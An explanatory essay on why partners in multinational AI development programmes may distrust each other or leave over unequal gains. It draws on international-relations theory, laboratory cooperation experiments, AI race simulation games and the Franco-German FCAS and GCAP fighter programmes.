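# Trust and unequal benefit in multinational AI development programmes

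## Why a partner that gains may still leave

In a multinational AI development programme, states or companies from more than one country pool resources to build artificial intelligence and share the results. Partners join because each lacks something that another has, or because none of them could pay for the work alone. No programme of this kind has yet built a frontier system, meaning one at or near the most capable level of its time. Much of what anyone can say about how partners would behave therefore comes from other technologies and from theory. The theory was developed around trade, arms control and the Cold War, and it can help us reason about partners' choices in AI but does not measure them.

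A joint programme can break up even when every partner gains from it. This can happen when one partner comes to believe, rightly or wrongly, that another is gaining more or will use its gains against the rest, and so starts to hold back effort or consider leaving.

### What partners put in and take out

A partner may contribute money, data, staff, know-how, a site with a power supply, access to its home market, or compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run AI systems. Know-how is harder to measure than money because a company can send engineers but tell them to keep their best methods to themselves, and even partners working alongside them may never find out.

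*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the United States could offer other governments in exchange for agreements on AI, sorts the possible benefits into four groups: money and resources, access to frontier AI, help with national security, and a role in a leading developer's decision-making. Access varies in degree, so two partners may both have it and still receive very unequal benefits. A government could share a narrow healthcare model instead of a general one, or a model one to three generations behind its best. It could limit the model's speed, or let the partner use it only through a monitored connection that the owner can cut at any time. Handing over the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is a much bigger concession, because whoever holds a copy can run it.

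A common benefit is a gain that exists only inside the programme, such as a model that two states train together and that neither could have trained alone. A private benefit is a gain that one partner uses elsewhere, as when a firm's engineers learn a training method on the joint project and apply it to the firm's own products. A contract can divide common benefits fairly easily, but it is much harder to write one that covers what engineers have learned.

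Partners can distrust each other for several reasons. One may suspect that the other side contributes less than it claims, since anyone who gets a fixed share of a joint result has some reason to let the others do the work (economists call this moral hazard in teams). It may accept the contributions but suspect that the gains are divided unfairly, especially in a learning race, where each side tries to absorb the other's skills first. Or it may think the division is fair but fear that the other side will undersell it, cut it off, or arm itself with what they built together. These doubts need different remedies. An auditor can settle an argument about contributed compute by counting processors, but can't learn from that count what the other side's defence ministry plans to do with the model.

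### The dispute over relative gains

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, scholars of international relations debated whether a state that gains from cooperation has reason to leave if its partner gains more. Liberal institutionalists held that states care mostly about absolute gains, meaning what they themselves get, and that institutions can help them cooperate. Realists held that states care about relative gains, meaning what they get compared with what the other gets.

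Joseph Grieco made the realist case in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He argued that each state must guard its own position, because no authority stands above states to enforce their promises and a partner may later become an opponent. He concluded that a state "will decline to join, will leave, or will sharply limit its commitment" when it believes that its partners gain more, even if its own absolute gain is large. In his formula, a state's utility is its own payoff minus *k* times the gap between the partner's payoff and its own, where *k* is the state's sensitivity to such gaps. Grieco held that *k* stays above zero even among allies. By this reasoning, a government may turn down a shared military AI system that would strengthen its own forces, because the system would strengthen an ally's forces more.

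Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, accepted the realist premises but still found Grieco too pessimistic. Lieshout's first objection is that Grieco's formula does not match his statement that a state will refuse an arrangement if its partner gains more. Suppose a state expects to gain 25 and its partner 60. The state would refuse according to that statement, but under the formula, with *k* (its sensitivity to gaps) at 0.7, it gets 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 and joins. Under the formula, then, a state that is moderately sensitive to gaps will accept quite a large one.

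Lieshout's other complaint, which matters more for joint programmes, is that Grieco compares the two partners with each other but not the deal with having no deal. A state may hate that its ally gains more from an alliance and still join if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. Conversely, a state that gains more than its partner will still stay out if it does better alone. A partner's outside option is what it would get by leaving or never joining, and predictions about who will leave are of little use without it.

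In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) granted that the pursuit of relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but found that the effect weakens considerably when there are more than two. He also found that it matters much less when the underlying situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, the game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. If two states share a military AI system, every advance by one worsens the other's relative position. In a programme of ten, a state that leaves because one partner gains more also falls behind the eight others, who go on cooperating without it.

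That would seem to favour large AI consortia, but Snidal made an exception for cases in which a few states are the most central actors, and only a few states house the leading AI developers. Lieshout argued that cooperation is easier in a group small enough for the members to notice when one of them fails to perform. Adding members to an AI programme may ease the fear that one partner will get ahead, but it may also make it harder to see which members are not doing their share.

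In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) built a simple game in which states' concern for relative gains follows from the constraints they face, in this case on the use of force. Earlier writers had mostly traced the disagreement over absolute and relative gains to different assumptions about what states want. In Powell's game, a partner's extra gain is a threat if the partner can turn it into military strength and use that strength without losing too much itself. Otherwise, a state can accept the smaller share and still benefit.

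The essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), which draws on Powell's work, argues that how much states care about the gap in gains depends on their security environment, for instance on whether weapons favour attack or defence, rather than on a fixed preference for absolute or relative gains. The essay also notes that the usual remedy for cheating, repeating the game so that a state that cheats now can be punished later, fails if one side can eliminate the other, because there may be no later round. *Sharing the AI Windfall* raises a similar worry about very advanced AI. Once others believe that the leading state could soon break its commitments with little or no penalty, they may refuse deals they would otherwise want.

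Powell's version is the most useful for AI because it allows the same two partners to behave differently over different systems. They might share a model for drug discovery without caring who profits more, but fall out over one that finds flaws in other countries' computer networks. This separation doesn't hold for general-purpose models, because a hospital and an army can use the same weights. *Sharing the AI Windfall* makes a related distinction between benefit-sharing, which leaves the relative power of giver and receiver roughly unchanged, and power-sharing, which shifts it. The paper calls this distinction fuzzy, and a large enough payment that the giver cannot take back does also shift power. By Powell's reasoning, partners in a military AI programme would haggle less over money than over who holds the weights and what each partner may do with them.

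*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* adopts the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner's sceptical view of the debate over absolute and relative gains. On this view, whatever states bargain over is divisible, so a better deal for one side is always a worse deal for the other, and all gains are relative. That is true of the division, but the partners in a joint programme first create part of what they then divide. A partner that leaves over the division therefore also gives up its share of the surplus. Whether it should leave can be calculated.

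### A worked example

Suppose a programme yields 100 and costs each of two partners 30, leaving a surplus of 40. Each partner values the deal at its own net gain minus *r* times the other's lead, where *r* corresponds to Grieco's *k*. If *r* is 0.5, each unit of the other's lead lowers the deal's value to a partner by half a unit.

| Split of the 100 | Weaker partner's net gain | Other's lead | Value if *r* = 0 | Value if *r* = 0.5 |
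|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 60/40 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 70/30 | 0 | 40 | 0 | −20 |

At a 70/30 split, the weaker partner gets back the 30 it put in. It loses nothing in absolute terms, but it values the deal at −20 and would rather leave. At 60/40, it makes a profit of 10 and is indifferent between staying and leaving.

Now suppose the weaker partner cannot see the split. The contract might divide 60 of the 100 equally, while the other 40 consists of private benefits that appear in no accounts. If each partner takes 20 of those, the real split is 50/50. If the stronger partner takes all 40, it is 70/30. Let *p* be the weaker partner's estimate of the chance that the split is 70/30. Staying is worth 20 to the weaker partner if the split is equal and −20 if it is 70/30, so the expected value of staying is 20(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 20 − 40*p*. If its outside option is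 worth 0, it stays only while *p* is 0.5 or less.

This distrust hurts an honest partner badly. If the real split is 50/50 but the weaker partner thinks there is a 0.6 chance that it is 70/30, the weaker partner leaves, and each side misses out on a gain of 20 that both wanted. Both would have stayed if the honest partner could have shown its accounts in a way the other believed.

A small improvement in the weaker partner's alternative can make it much less tolerant of doubt. If a modest offer from another consortium raises its outside option from 0 to 5, the partner needs 20 − 40*p* to be at least 5, and the limit on *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

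When *r* and the outside option are both 0, staying is worth 20 − 20*p*. This is never negative, so a partner with no concern for the other's lead always stays, however suspicious it is (at *p* = 1 it is indifferent, and by convention it stays). If the outside option is worth 5, the same partner's limit falls to 0.75, and it leaves when *p* is higher. A partner that doesn't care about relative gains may therefore still leave over a hidden split if it has a better alternative.

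Lieshout's and Snidal's points apply again if the set-up changes in either of two ways. Suppose first that the stronger partner could carry on alone and net 10. It would then keep its lead even if the weaker partner left. The weaker partner would get 0 while the other gained 10, an outcome it values at −5, so it stays until *p* passes 0.625. It will remain even when it thinks the programme is probably unfair, because being left behind is worse. A government that could not build a frontier system by itself may well be in this position.

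Snidal's point can be illustrated by adding a third state to the original two-partner example. This state is outside the programme and gains nothing. If the weaker partner compares itself with the average of the other two states, the 50/50 split is now worth 25 to it, because it pulls ahead of the outsider, and the 70/30 split is worth −10 instead of −20. The limit on *p* rises from 0.5 to about 0.71.

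The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *r* for a government in an AI programme. On Powell's account, *r* would rise as the shared system came closer to military use. In the basic case, the limit on *p* has already fallen to one third when *r* is 1.

### Trust as a threshold

The weaker partner in the example holds a belief about a split. The political scientist Andrew Kydd treated beliefs about intentions in much the same way, first in the article *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and then in a 2005 book. He defines trust as one side's estimate of the probability that the other would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A state cooperates when that probability is above a threshold set by the payoffs.

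Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give payoffs that illustrate this. A benign player gets 2 if both sides cooperate, 1 if it exploits the other's cooperation, 0 if neither cooperates, and −1 if it cooperates alone. A hostile player gets 2 from exploiting and only 1 from mutual cooperation, so in a single round it always defects. If a benign player thinks there is a probability *t* that the other is also benign and will cooperate, then cooperating is worth 2*t* − (1 − *t*) to it and defecting is worth *t*. The two are equal at *t* = 0.5. Below that, two benign players will both defect, even though each would prefer mutual cooperation, because neither trusts the other enough.

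Players cannot prove good intentions just by stating them, because a hostile player can make the same statements. Kydd's answer is the costly signal, an act that someone with bad intentions would be unwilling to take. In his model the players meet twice, the first time for smaller stakes. Cooperating in the first round means passing up a chance to exploit the other player, which is a loss only for a hostile player. Both types lose equally if the other side exploits them. A benign player is therefore always more willing to take the risk, and there should be some level of first-round stakes at which only benign players cooperate.

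If trust starts at 0.2, far below the threshold, and the first-round stakes are half the second-round stakes, a hostile player expects 0.2 from defecting at once and 0.1 from cooperating first in order to cheat later, so it defects. A benign player expects 0.2 from cooperating in the first round and 0.1 from defecting, so it cooperates, and each side learns whom it faces. This fails when the first-round stakes are 0.3 of the second-round stakes, because the hostile player does better by pretending to be benign. It also fails at 0.8, because the benign player will no longer risk cooperating. For these payoffs, the first-round stakes must be between 0.4 and about 0.67 of the second-round stakes. If trust starts at 0.1, they must be between 0.2 and 0.25. A workable range always exists, as Kydd claimed, but it is narrow when trust is very low.

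*Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends that rivals who have little trust in each other proceed in small, reversible steps. China, for example, might at first halt its frontier AI work without dismantling it. Kydd's reasoning also supports small steps, but it implies that they can be too small. A state that lends its partners a model three generations old risks so little that a state planning to cheat them later would do the same. The first step must risk enough that a state planning to cheat would not want to take it.

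Yoder and Haynes tested the model on people in a laboratory. Signals worked in the direction Kydd expected, and worked best at intermediate stakes. But the players cooperated much less often than the model predicts, and they remained quite unsure of each other even after the most credible signals. Low starting trust also hurt cooperation, contrary to Kydd's theory. The narrowing range may be part of the reason, though Yoder and Haynes put more weight on psychology and the habit of assuming the worst. Their subjects were not governments, but they found even the simplest version of the problem hard with the payoffs in front of them. Partners in an AI programme would also have to guess the payoffs.

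### What makes cooperation between AI developers easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, brought this kind of reasoning to AI. All three were then at OpenAI, and their subject is companies, each of which would prefer careful development but fears that a less careful competitor will overtake it, the situation that models of an AI race describe. To cooperate is to keep up an acceptable level of investment in safety; to defect is to let it slide. A company cooperates if

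*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*,

where *p* is the chance it gives to the other's cooperation, *a* is its payoff when both cooperate, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when it alone defects, and *d* when both defect. Each term gives one factor that makes cooperation more likely. Yoder and Haynes's payoffs for a benign player fit the same inequality, with a threshold of 0.5, and the last column of the table shows a change in each payoff that would bring the threshold down to a third.

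| Factor in Askell and colleagues | Meaning | What might supply it in a joint AI programme | Change that lowers the threshold from 1/2 to 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | More confidence that the others will cooperate | A record of kept promises; open accounts | None: the threshold stays and the belief rises towards it |
| Shared upside | More value in mutual cooperation | A system that no partner could build alone | *a* from 2 to 3 |
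| Low exposure | Less to lose by cooperating alone | Payment in stages; access that the owner can revoke | *b* from −1 to −0.5 |
| Low advantage | Less to gain by failing to reciprocate | Penalties; limits on private use | *c* from 1 to 0 |
| Shared downside | Less value in mutual defection | A costly or dangerous race if the programme fails | *d* from 0 to −0.5 |

In this example, cutting the loss from being exploited by half a unit has the same effect as adding a whole unit to the shared gain. A nervous partner may care more about what happens to its money and know-how if the others let it down than about the size of the shared gain, which founders of joint programmes like to talk about.

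Askell and colleagues also include an "unwarranted focus on relative gains and losses" among the mistaken beliefs that hinder cooperation. Between companies that sell software, such a focus is often unwarranted. Between states, it depends first on Powell's question of whether the partner can turn its lead into force. If it can, the focus is warranted, and better information will not remove it. Askell and colleagues' framework can still cover this case, because a larger military payoff from defecting raises *c* for the state that cheats and lowers *b* for the state it cheats, and both changes increase the trust that the partners need.

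Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis simplifies real cooperation, which comes in degrees. A company may also neglect safety without ever deciding to, and outsiders often cannot tell whether it is living up to an agreement. This uncertainty is dangerous because when one company visibly trusts another more, the other has reason to trust it more in return, and a loss of trust spreads in the same way. If a partner mistakes an honest delay for cheating and visibly pulls back, the honest side has good reason to pull back too. Askell and colleagues therefore see some strategic value in forgiveness, which can keep one error or misreading from setting off a mutual loss of trust.

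## Experiments on cooperation when gains are unequal

Economists and psychologists study joint efforts in the laboratory mostly through the public goods game. Each player gets some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and pays it out to all the players, including those who put in nothing. The group earns most if everyone gives everything, but each player earns more by giving less. Partners in a joint AI programme face the same moral hazard.

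Most cooperation experiments make all players alike. Some make them unequal in what they start with, how much their contributions are worth, or what they get back.

### Unequal partners and unequal returns

For *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019), Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues recruited 436 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play in pairs. Players could differ in endowment (the tokens they got each round) and productivity (the factor by which the experimenters multiplied their contribution before splitting the pot equally). About 40 pairs completed each of five treatments. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, after which each round had a 50 per cent chance of being the last. Players knew both endowments and productivities, and saw their partner's contribution after every round.

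To see when full cooperation can last, suppose that each player gives everything until the other holds something back, and from then on gives nothing. Holding back saves a player money now but costs it the other's contributions later. Both therefore keep giving if, for each of them,

δ × *m′* × *e′* / 2 ≥ (1 − *m* / 2) × *e*,

where *e* and *m* are the player's own endowment and productivity, *e′* and *m′* are the other player's, and δ is the chance that another round follows. The last two columns of the table follow from the rules of the game and this formula, and do not show what players actually did.

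| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Each player's gain per round if both give everything | Lowest δ at which both keep giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 30 and 30 | 0.25 |
| Unequal endowments | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 5 and 55 | 0.75 |
| Unequal productivity | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 30 and 30 | 0.37 |
| Aligned inequality | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 12.5 and 62.5 | 0.23 |
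| Misaligned inequality | 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 47.5 and −2.5 | None |

The players behaved much as one would expect from the last column. Unequal endowments alone made both players give less. Aligned inequality, where the more productive player also had the larger endowment, produced the largest surplus of the five treatments. Most of the better-endowed players in those pairs gave the same fraction of their tokens as their partners, even though this meant giving three times as many. When the less productive player had the larger endowment, cooperation quickly broke down.

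The results from the aligned pairs fit poorly with the view that partners guard a lead. If both players give everything, the better-endowed player loses a 50-token lead and both finish with 87.5. A player who subtracted half of the other's extra gain, as the weaker partner did in the earlier worked example, would value this outcome at 12.5 − 25 = −12.5 and refuse, but most did not refuse. Perhaps they didn't mind losing a lead over a stranger, or perhaps they thought equal final balances were fair. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and a government that is ahead in military AI would probably mind more about losing its lead.

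The misaligned pairs could have failed even without envy. The better-endowed player starts each round with 75 tokens and ends it with 72.5 if both give everything, so it does better with no joint effort, which is Lieshout's point about the outside option. In 12.4 per cent of rounds, the poorer player gave all 25 of its tokens and the richer player also gave 25, a third of what it had. Under these rules, that leaves each of them exactly 15 better off, so two partners who agree on the numbers could still disagree about whether the richer one was being fair.

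For a joint AI programme, the result supports giving most of the compute to the team that uses it best, even if this looks lopsided. Hauser and colleagues caution that too much inequality always prevents cooperation, and that the right amount is hard to find when players' productivities are not known precisely. By their formula, players with productivities of 1.9 and 1.3 cooperate most easily when the more productive one holds about 69 per cent of the tokens. Partners in an AI programme have no such figures for each other's engineers, and each has reason to exaggerate how productive its own engineers are.

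Partners can also contribute equally but get unequal returns. Hauser and colleagues simulated this case and found that cooperation can still evolve if neither player's share of the pot is too large, though it becomes more fragile. With equal endowments and a productivity of 1.6, a player who gets 40 per cent of the pot needs a δ of at least 0.56 to keep giving, compared with 0.25 when the split is equal.

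People also seem to dislike unequal returns in themselves. *Equality and efficiency shape cooperation in multiple-public-goods provision problems* reports five preregistered experiments with 900 participants in all. In the first, participants could contribute to two common pots at once. They contributed more to the pot that paid everyone equally, and more to the pot that paid better overall. These preferences conflict when the most productive joint project favours one partner.

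### When falling short earns nothing

In Hauser and colleagues' game, every extra token produces a little more, but some joint projects are worth little until contributions reach a minimum. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, compared the two situations with more than 1,600 participants playing in person in groups of two or four. When returns rose in proportion to contributions, aligned inequality again produced the largest surplus. When the group got a fixed reward only if contributions reached a threshold, unequal endowments lowered the total payoff, whether or not the more productive players had more to give.

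Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to what players think is fair. In one of their threshold games, two equally productive players need to contribute 24 tokens between them, and each then receives 20. If both start with 24, each should give 12 under nearly any idea of fairness. If one starts with 36 and the other with 12, equal contributions would take everything the poorer player has. Contributions proportional to their starting tokens would be 18 and 6. To end up with equal holdings, the richer player would have to give all 24, and would then be 4 tokens worse off than without the project. Players who favour different rules can easily miss a target they both want to reach.

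A joint attempt at a frontier system is probably more like the threshold game, because partners who fall short may get a model no better than one they could have rented. In that case, the partners would need to agree early on a rule for who pays what, in addition to giving the most compute to the most capable team.

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, tested whether talking helps unequal partners reach a target. They put 240 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. A group that had paid in less than €120 by the end faced a 50 per cent chance of losing all its remaining money.

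A computer made the choices in the first three rounds. In the equal groups, it contributed €2 a round for each player. In the unequal groups, it contributed €4 a round for each of three players and nothing for the other three, leaving the first three with €28 each and the others with €40. The account held €36 in both cases. In some groups, players could announce after the third and seventh rounds how much they meant to give, but these pledges were not binding.

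| | Groups that reached the target, without pledges | Groups that reached the target, with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal starting points | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal starting points | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Each condition had only ten groups, so these differences are suggestive at best. If inequality made no difference, a gap at least as large as five groups against two, in the same direction, would occur by chance about 17 times in 100. For the rise from two to six among unequal groups, Tavoni and colleagues report a one-sided *p* of 0.085, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

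The evidence on how groups succeeded is stronger. If everyone paid €2 in each remaining round, a rich player would finish with €26, compared with an expected €20 if nobody paid anything more. A poor player would get €14 either way, and so had no reason to contribute unless the rich paid more than an equal share. In successful groups the rich did so, and by the end rich and poor had each paid about €20 in total. In failing groups the rich had paid €12.83 on average and the poor €18.17. In the fourth round, the first in which anyone had a choice, rich players already gave more in groups that later succeeded (€3.17) than in groups that failed (€2.06). This does not prove that early generosity caused success, since some groups may have had more cooperative members.

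Afterwards, 90 per cent of the poor players but only 62 per cent of the rich agreed that the rich should pay more, although chance alone had decided who was rich. A state or company that built its own data centres would presumably feel even more entitled to keep what they produce.

Players paid close to what they pledged. In the unequal groups, members together pledged €32.6 for the last three rounds and paid €31.8. But everyone saw every payment after each round, so they would have noticed a broken pledge at once. Partners in an AI programme could check a pledge of money or compute this way, but not a pledge to send their best methods.

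Unequal resources can also affect what partners choose to build. In *Pro-Rich and Progressive*, Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues let groups choose among several projects that each needed a minimum sum. Groups tended to settle on the project their wealthiest member preferred, and to fund it successfully. Partners in a joint programme may therefore cooperate on a project that mainly serves the partner with the most compute.

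### When voters learn what the other country gains

Governments that join an AI programme also have to defend it at home. Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, studied how Americans judge a trade policy when they know how it affects the other country. In December 2013 they described such a policy to 2,350 people from a nationally representative panel. Some read that America would gain jobs and the partner country would lose them, some that America would lose jobs and the partner would gain them, and others that both would gain jobs.

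Support was 69 per cent higher on average when America gained. In those cases, average support did not differ significantly by whether the partner country gained or lost, at 2.78 in one version and 2.74 in the other on a four-point scale (*p* = 0.64). When one American lost a job and 1,000 people in the partner country gained one, only 22 per cent were in favour.

The average combines two opposite reactions. In a survey about two months earlier, Mutz and Kim had measured social dominance orientation, meaning how far a person prefers hierarchy to equality between groups. People below the median on this scale liked the policy more when both countries gained, while those above it liked it more when the partner lost. The half of the sample who had said that trade helps one country at the other's expense also preferred the partner to lose. The article's abstract presents the partner's loss as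 important to public support in general, but the data show this only for the two groups that preferred it.

The split partly followed party lines. Republicans were more supportive than Democrats when America gained and the partner lost, and less supportive when both gained. If the same holds for AI, an election partway through a multi-year programme could change how much a country minds its partner's gains.

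Mutz and Kim told respondents of the same American gains in both versions, but respondents thought America gained less when the partner gained too. A partner's visible success may therefore make voters think their own country is doing badly, even if its benefits have not changed.

The survey doesn't test the case that worried Grieco, in which both sides gain but the partner gains more, because respondents who read that both countries would gain assumed the gains were roughly equal. The benefits were also jobs, which a rival cannot easily turn into military power. By Powell's reasoning, voters might worry much more about a partner's gain in military AI.

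### Inequality that partners only suspect

The players in Hauser and colleagues' pairs, Wang and colleagues' groups and Tavoni and colleagues' groups could all see the inequality between them. Mutz and Kim's respondents were also told who would gain, though they were already suspicious, and only 11 per cent had said beforehand that trade creates jobs on both sides. A partner in an AI programme, by contrast, may know only what it contributes itself and have to guess the rest.

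Hauser, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2019) found that people punish the poor and reward the rich when inequality is invisible. One plausible reason is that people judge by the contributions they can see. If incomes are hidden, a player who gives all of 25 tokens looks less generous than one who gives 40 out of 75. Similarly, a small state that commits most of its national compute to a joint programme may look like a free-rider next to a company that lends a small fraction of its own.

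Hidden inequality still differs from suspected inequality, because people who don't know that incomes differ have nothing to suspect. The weaker partner in the earlier worked example, by contrast, estimates the probability that the other side takes a hidden extra share, and can leave. An experiment could test this by telling players the odds of a hidden extra share, letting them leave with a fixed sum, and recording the odds at which they leave. It would also give a first measurement of how much players care about the other player's lead.

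### Simulation games on AI races

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which players act as governments and technology companies racing to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

Cooperation was difficult in these games and usually came about when a government nationalised its companies or formed a partnership with them. Players tended to form national blocs, with American companies siding with the United States and Chinese companies with China. Even after agreeing to slow down and concentrate on safety, players struggled to trust one another, and deception was common. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most frequent events. Games that ended well almost always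 involved coordination between competitors.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a good outcome often requires an agreement that protects each state's autonomy and values, and to doubt that states and laboratories would ever contribute equally to safety. If they are right, a trailing state may accept quite unequal contributions and gains once it has some assurance about how the leader will use its lead.

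This is weak evidence about how real partners would behave. The lessons come from what three lead facilitators, who also co-wrote the paper, recalled in structured interviews. People remember dramatic betrayals more easily than agreements that held. The game also starts players in a race and is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so it is unsurprising that they often race. Without comparing games with equal and unequal gains, nobody can tell how much of the distrust came from inequality. The games are more useful for finding ways a joint programme could fail, such as a partner stealing model weights, than for estimating how often it would fail.

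### From students and voters to governments

Players in Hauser and colleagues' experiment earned an average bonus of $1.70, and students in Tavoni and colleagues' experiment could lose at most €40. A government may risk billions, or its military position. Larger stakes might make partners work harder to avoid failure, but a partner that cooperates alone would also lose more, and these experiments cannot show which effect is larger.

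Repeated laboratory games make cooperation look easier than it is likely to be in an AI programme. A player in an online game can watch a partner for 20 rounds and respond to a low contribution in the next round, whereas an AI programme may have only a few large decisions, such as whether to fund the next training run. If one partner expects to be able to carry on alone soon, another round becomes less likely and there is less reason to keep contributing. In Hauser and colleagues' game, pairs with unequal endowments and equal productivity need a probability of another round (δ) of at least 0.75 to sustain cooperation, so moderate doubt about whether the game will continue is enough to end it.

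Officials may be no less prone to zero-sum thinking than students, even though governments have advisers who can do the arithmetic that a student might get wrong. Mutz and Kim found zero-sum views of trade more often among older, better-educated and richer Americans. Advisers also work for particular ministries, and a defence ministry has good reason to focus on a partner's gains.

The biggest difference may be that governments can write contracts. In the misaligned pairs, full cooperation would have left one player 47.5 tokens better off and the other 2.5 worse off. If the winner had paid the loser 25 tokens, each would have gained 22.5, but the rules did not allow such a payment. Governments can make one, in money or in access to the finished model. They would first have to agree on how much each side had gained, and money may not compensate a government for its partner's military use of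 the model.

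## Two joint fighter programmes, one abandoned and one continuing

Governments that build fighter aircraft together still have serious disputes, even though they can write contracts that laboratory players could not. Their programmes resemble a joint project to build a frontier AI system in several ways. They cost tens of billions, which few states want to pay alone. The product is a weapon, so by Powell's reasoning a partner's larger gain can be a threat. Each company also brings know-how that it guards even from allies.

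France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017 and agreed in June 2026 to drop its joint aircraft. Britain, Italy and Japan launched the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) in 2022 and are still designing theirs. Each programme planned a piloted jet that would fly with drones and exchange data with them. The GCAP jet is meant to use AI to process sensor data, support the pilot's decisions and work with drones, according to 24 Канал's *Великобритания, Италия и Япония выделили 4,6 миллиарда фунтов на истребитель шестого поколения*.

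Fighter programmes differ from AI programmes in two ways that limit the comparison. A new fighter takes well over a decade to build, while an AI model can fall behind within months. A partner that leaves an AI programme with a copy of the model weights also has the finished product, whereas one that leaves a fighter programme halfway takes some drawings and some experienced engineers.

### Work in return for payment

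Workshare is the part of a joint programme's work that goes to each country's companies. Governments often tie it to payment, under a rule known as *juste retour*, or fair return. A state that pays 30 per cent of the cost expects its industry to get about 30 per cent of the contracts. According to Mediafax's *Italia se opune planurilor Germaniei de a participa la dezvoltarea unui avion*, relaying Financial Times reporting, Germany now wants to join GCAP on these terms, as a full member that pays its share of the cost and receives a significant part of the contracts in return.

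The rule suits partners who distrust each other, because an auditor can add up payments and contracts. But it measures work by price, and a company can learn much more from one contract than from another at the same price. A company paid €1 billion to write flight-control software may learn a good deal about designing the next fighter, but it probably wouldn't if it were paid the same amount to make landing gear. In an AI programme, the partner that runs the data centre and the partner that designs the training method could receive equal sums but gain very unequal skills.

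Fair return can also send work to the wrong company, because companies from the country that pays the most get the most work whether or not they are the best at it. In Hauser and colleagues' study, pairs of players produced the most when the more productive player had more to work with.

Partners usually set separate terms for background knowledge, which a company had before the programme began, and foreground knowledge, which the programme itself produces. Foreground knowledge is easier to share because the partners paid for it together. A company may have spent decades and its own money building its background knowledge, yet its partners may need some of it to repair or modify the aircraft. If the company refuses to share it, the partners will depend on that company to maintain an aircraft they own, but sharing it may teach a competitor.

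The same problem would arise with a jointly trained model. The weights would be foreground, while any data-cleaning and training software that one partner brought to the programme would be background. Without that software, the other partners could use the model but might struggle to train its successor.

### How FCAS lost its aircraft

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, and Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, launched FCAS in July 2017. From about 2040, its new jet was to replace France's Rafales and the German and Spanish Eurofighters. Spain joined in 2019. Rinke (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, puts the cost of the whole project at €100 billion.

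In 2019 the two main companies agreed that France's Dassault Aviation would lead the fighter and the European group Airbus would lead the drones and the "combat cloud", the secure network linking all the aircraft, according to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners*, a summary of a report by the aviation site AeroTime. (El Español's *Airbus no da por muerto al FCAS pero recuerda que el proyecto* (2026) instead describes the Spanish company Indra as leading the cloud.) The companies expected a first test aircraft to fly in 2026.

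Dassault led the fighter but did not have a majority, because Airbus represented the industries of two of the three countries once Spain had joined. According to *Tranh chấp giữa Dassault và Airbus khiến tiêm kích FCAS chính thức*, a second-hand account on the Vietnamese news site Soha, Dassault claimed the leading role and a much larger share of the work, while the German side held to existing agreements on equal participation.

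An equal division could be by country or by company. If France, Germany and Spain each get a third, Dassault's side has one third and Airbus's side has two. If Dassault and Airbus each get half, France has as much as Germany and Spain together. Division by country looks fair to a German or Spanish taxpayer, but Dassault might see it as being responsible for an aircraft on which others can outvote it.

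Both companies had a reasonable case. Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, insisted on effective control of the fighter's development. Whoever is responsible for a fighter's safety needs the power to settle design arguments and to drop a supplier that performs badly. Airbus and German industry objected to losing influence over decisions. A state that pays an equal share, and whose companies get an equal share of the work, may still learn little if its partner makes all the difficult choices.

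The partners disagreed on most of what a joint design team has to decide. Up in the Sky's *Europese straaljager lijkt uiteen te vallen* (2026) lists the division of tasks, the choice of suppliers and control over the design. UA.News adds intellectual property rights, which are usually the legal issue in disputes over background and foreground knowledge. Each side also accused the other of failing to deliver its components, according to Soha.

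Little of the project's planned €100 billion had been committed. Julien, in *The Death of FCAS*, counts about €155 million in 2020 and €3.2 billion at the end of 2022, together about 3.4 per cent of the planned cost, and says this had produced no airworthy test aircraft.

By early 2026 politicians were openly discussing the end of the joint programme. On 18 February Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said on a podcast that France needed a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and operate from an aircraft carrier. "That's not what we currently need in the German military," he said. Space Daily's *Airbus says will back two new European fighter jets 'if clients request'* (2026) also reports the response from Macron's office that the three states' military needs had not changed and had included French nuclear deterrence from the outset. Guillaume Faury, the head of Airbus, then said his company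 would support building two separate fighters if its customers asked for them.

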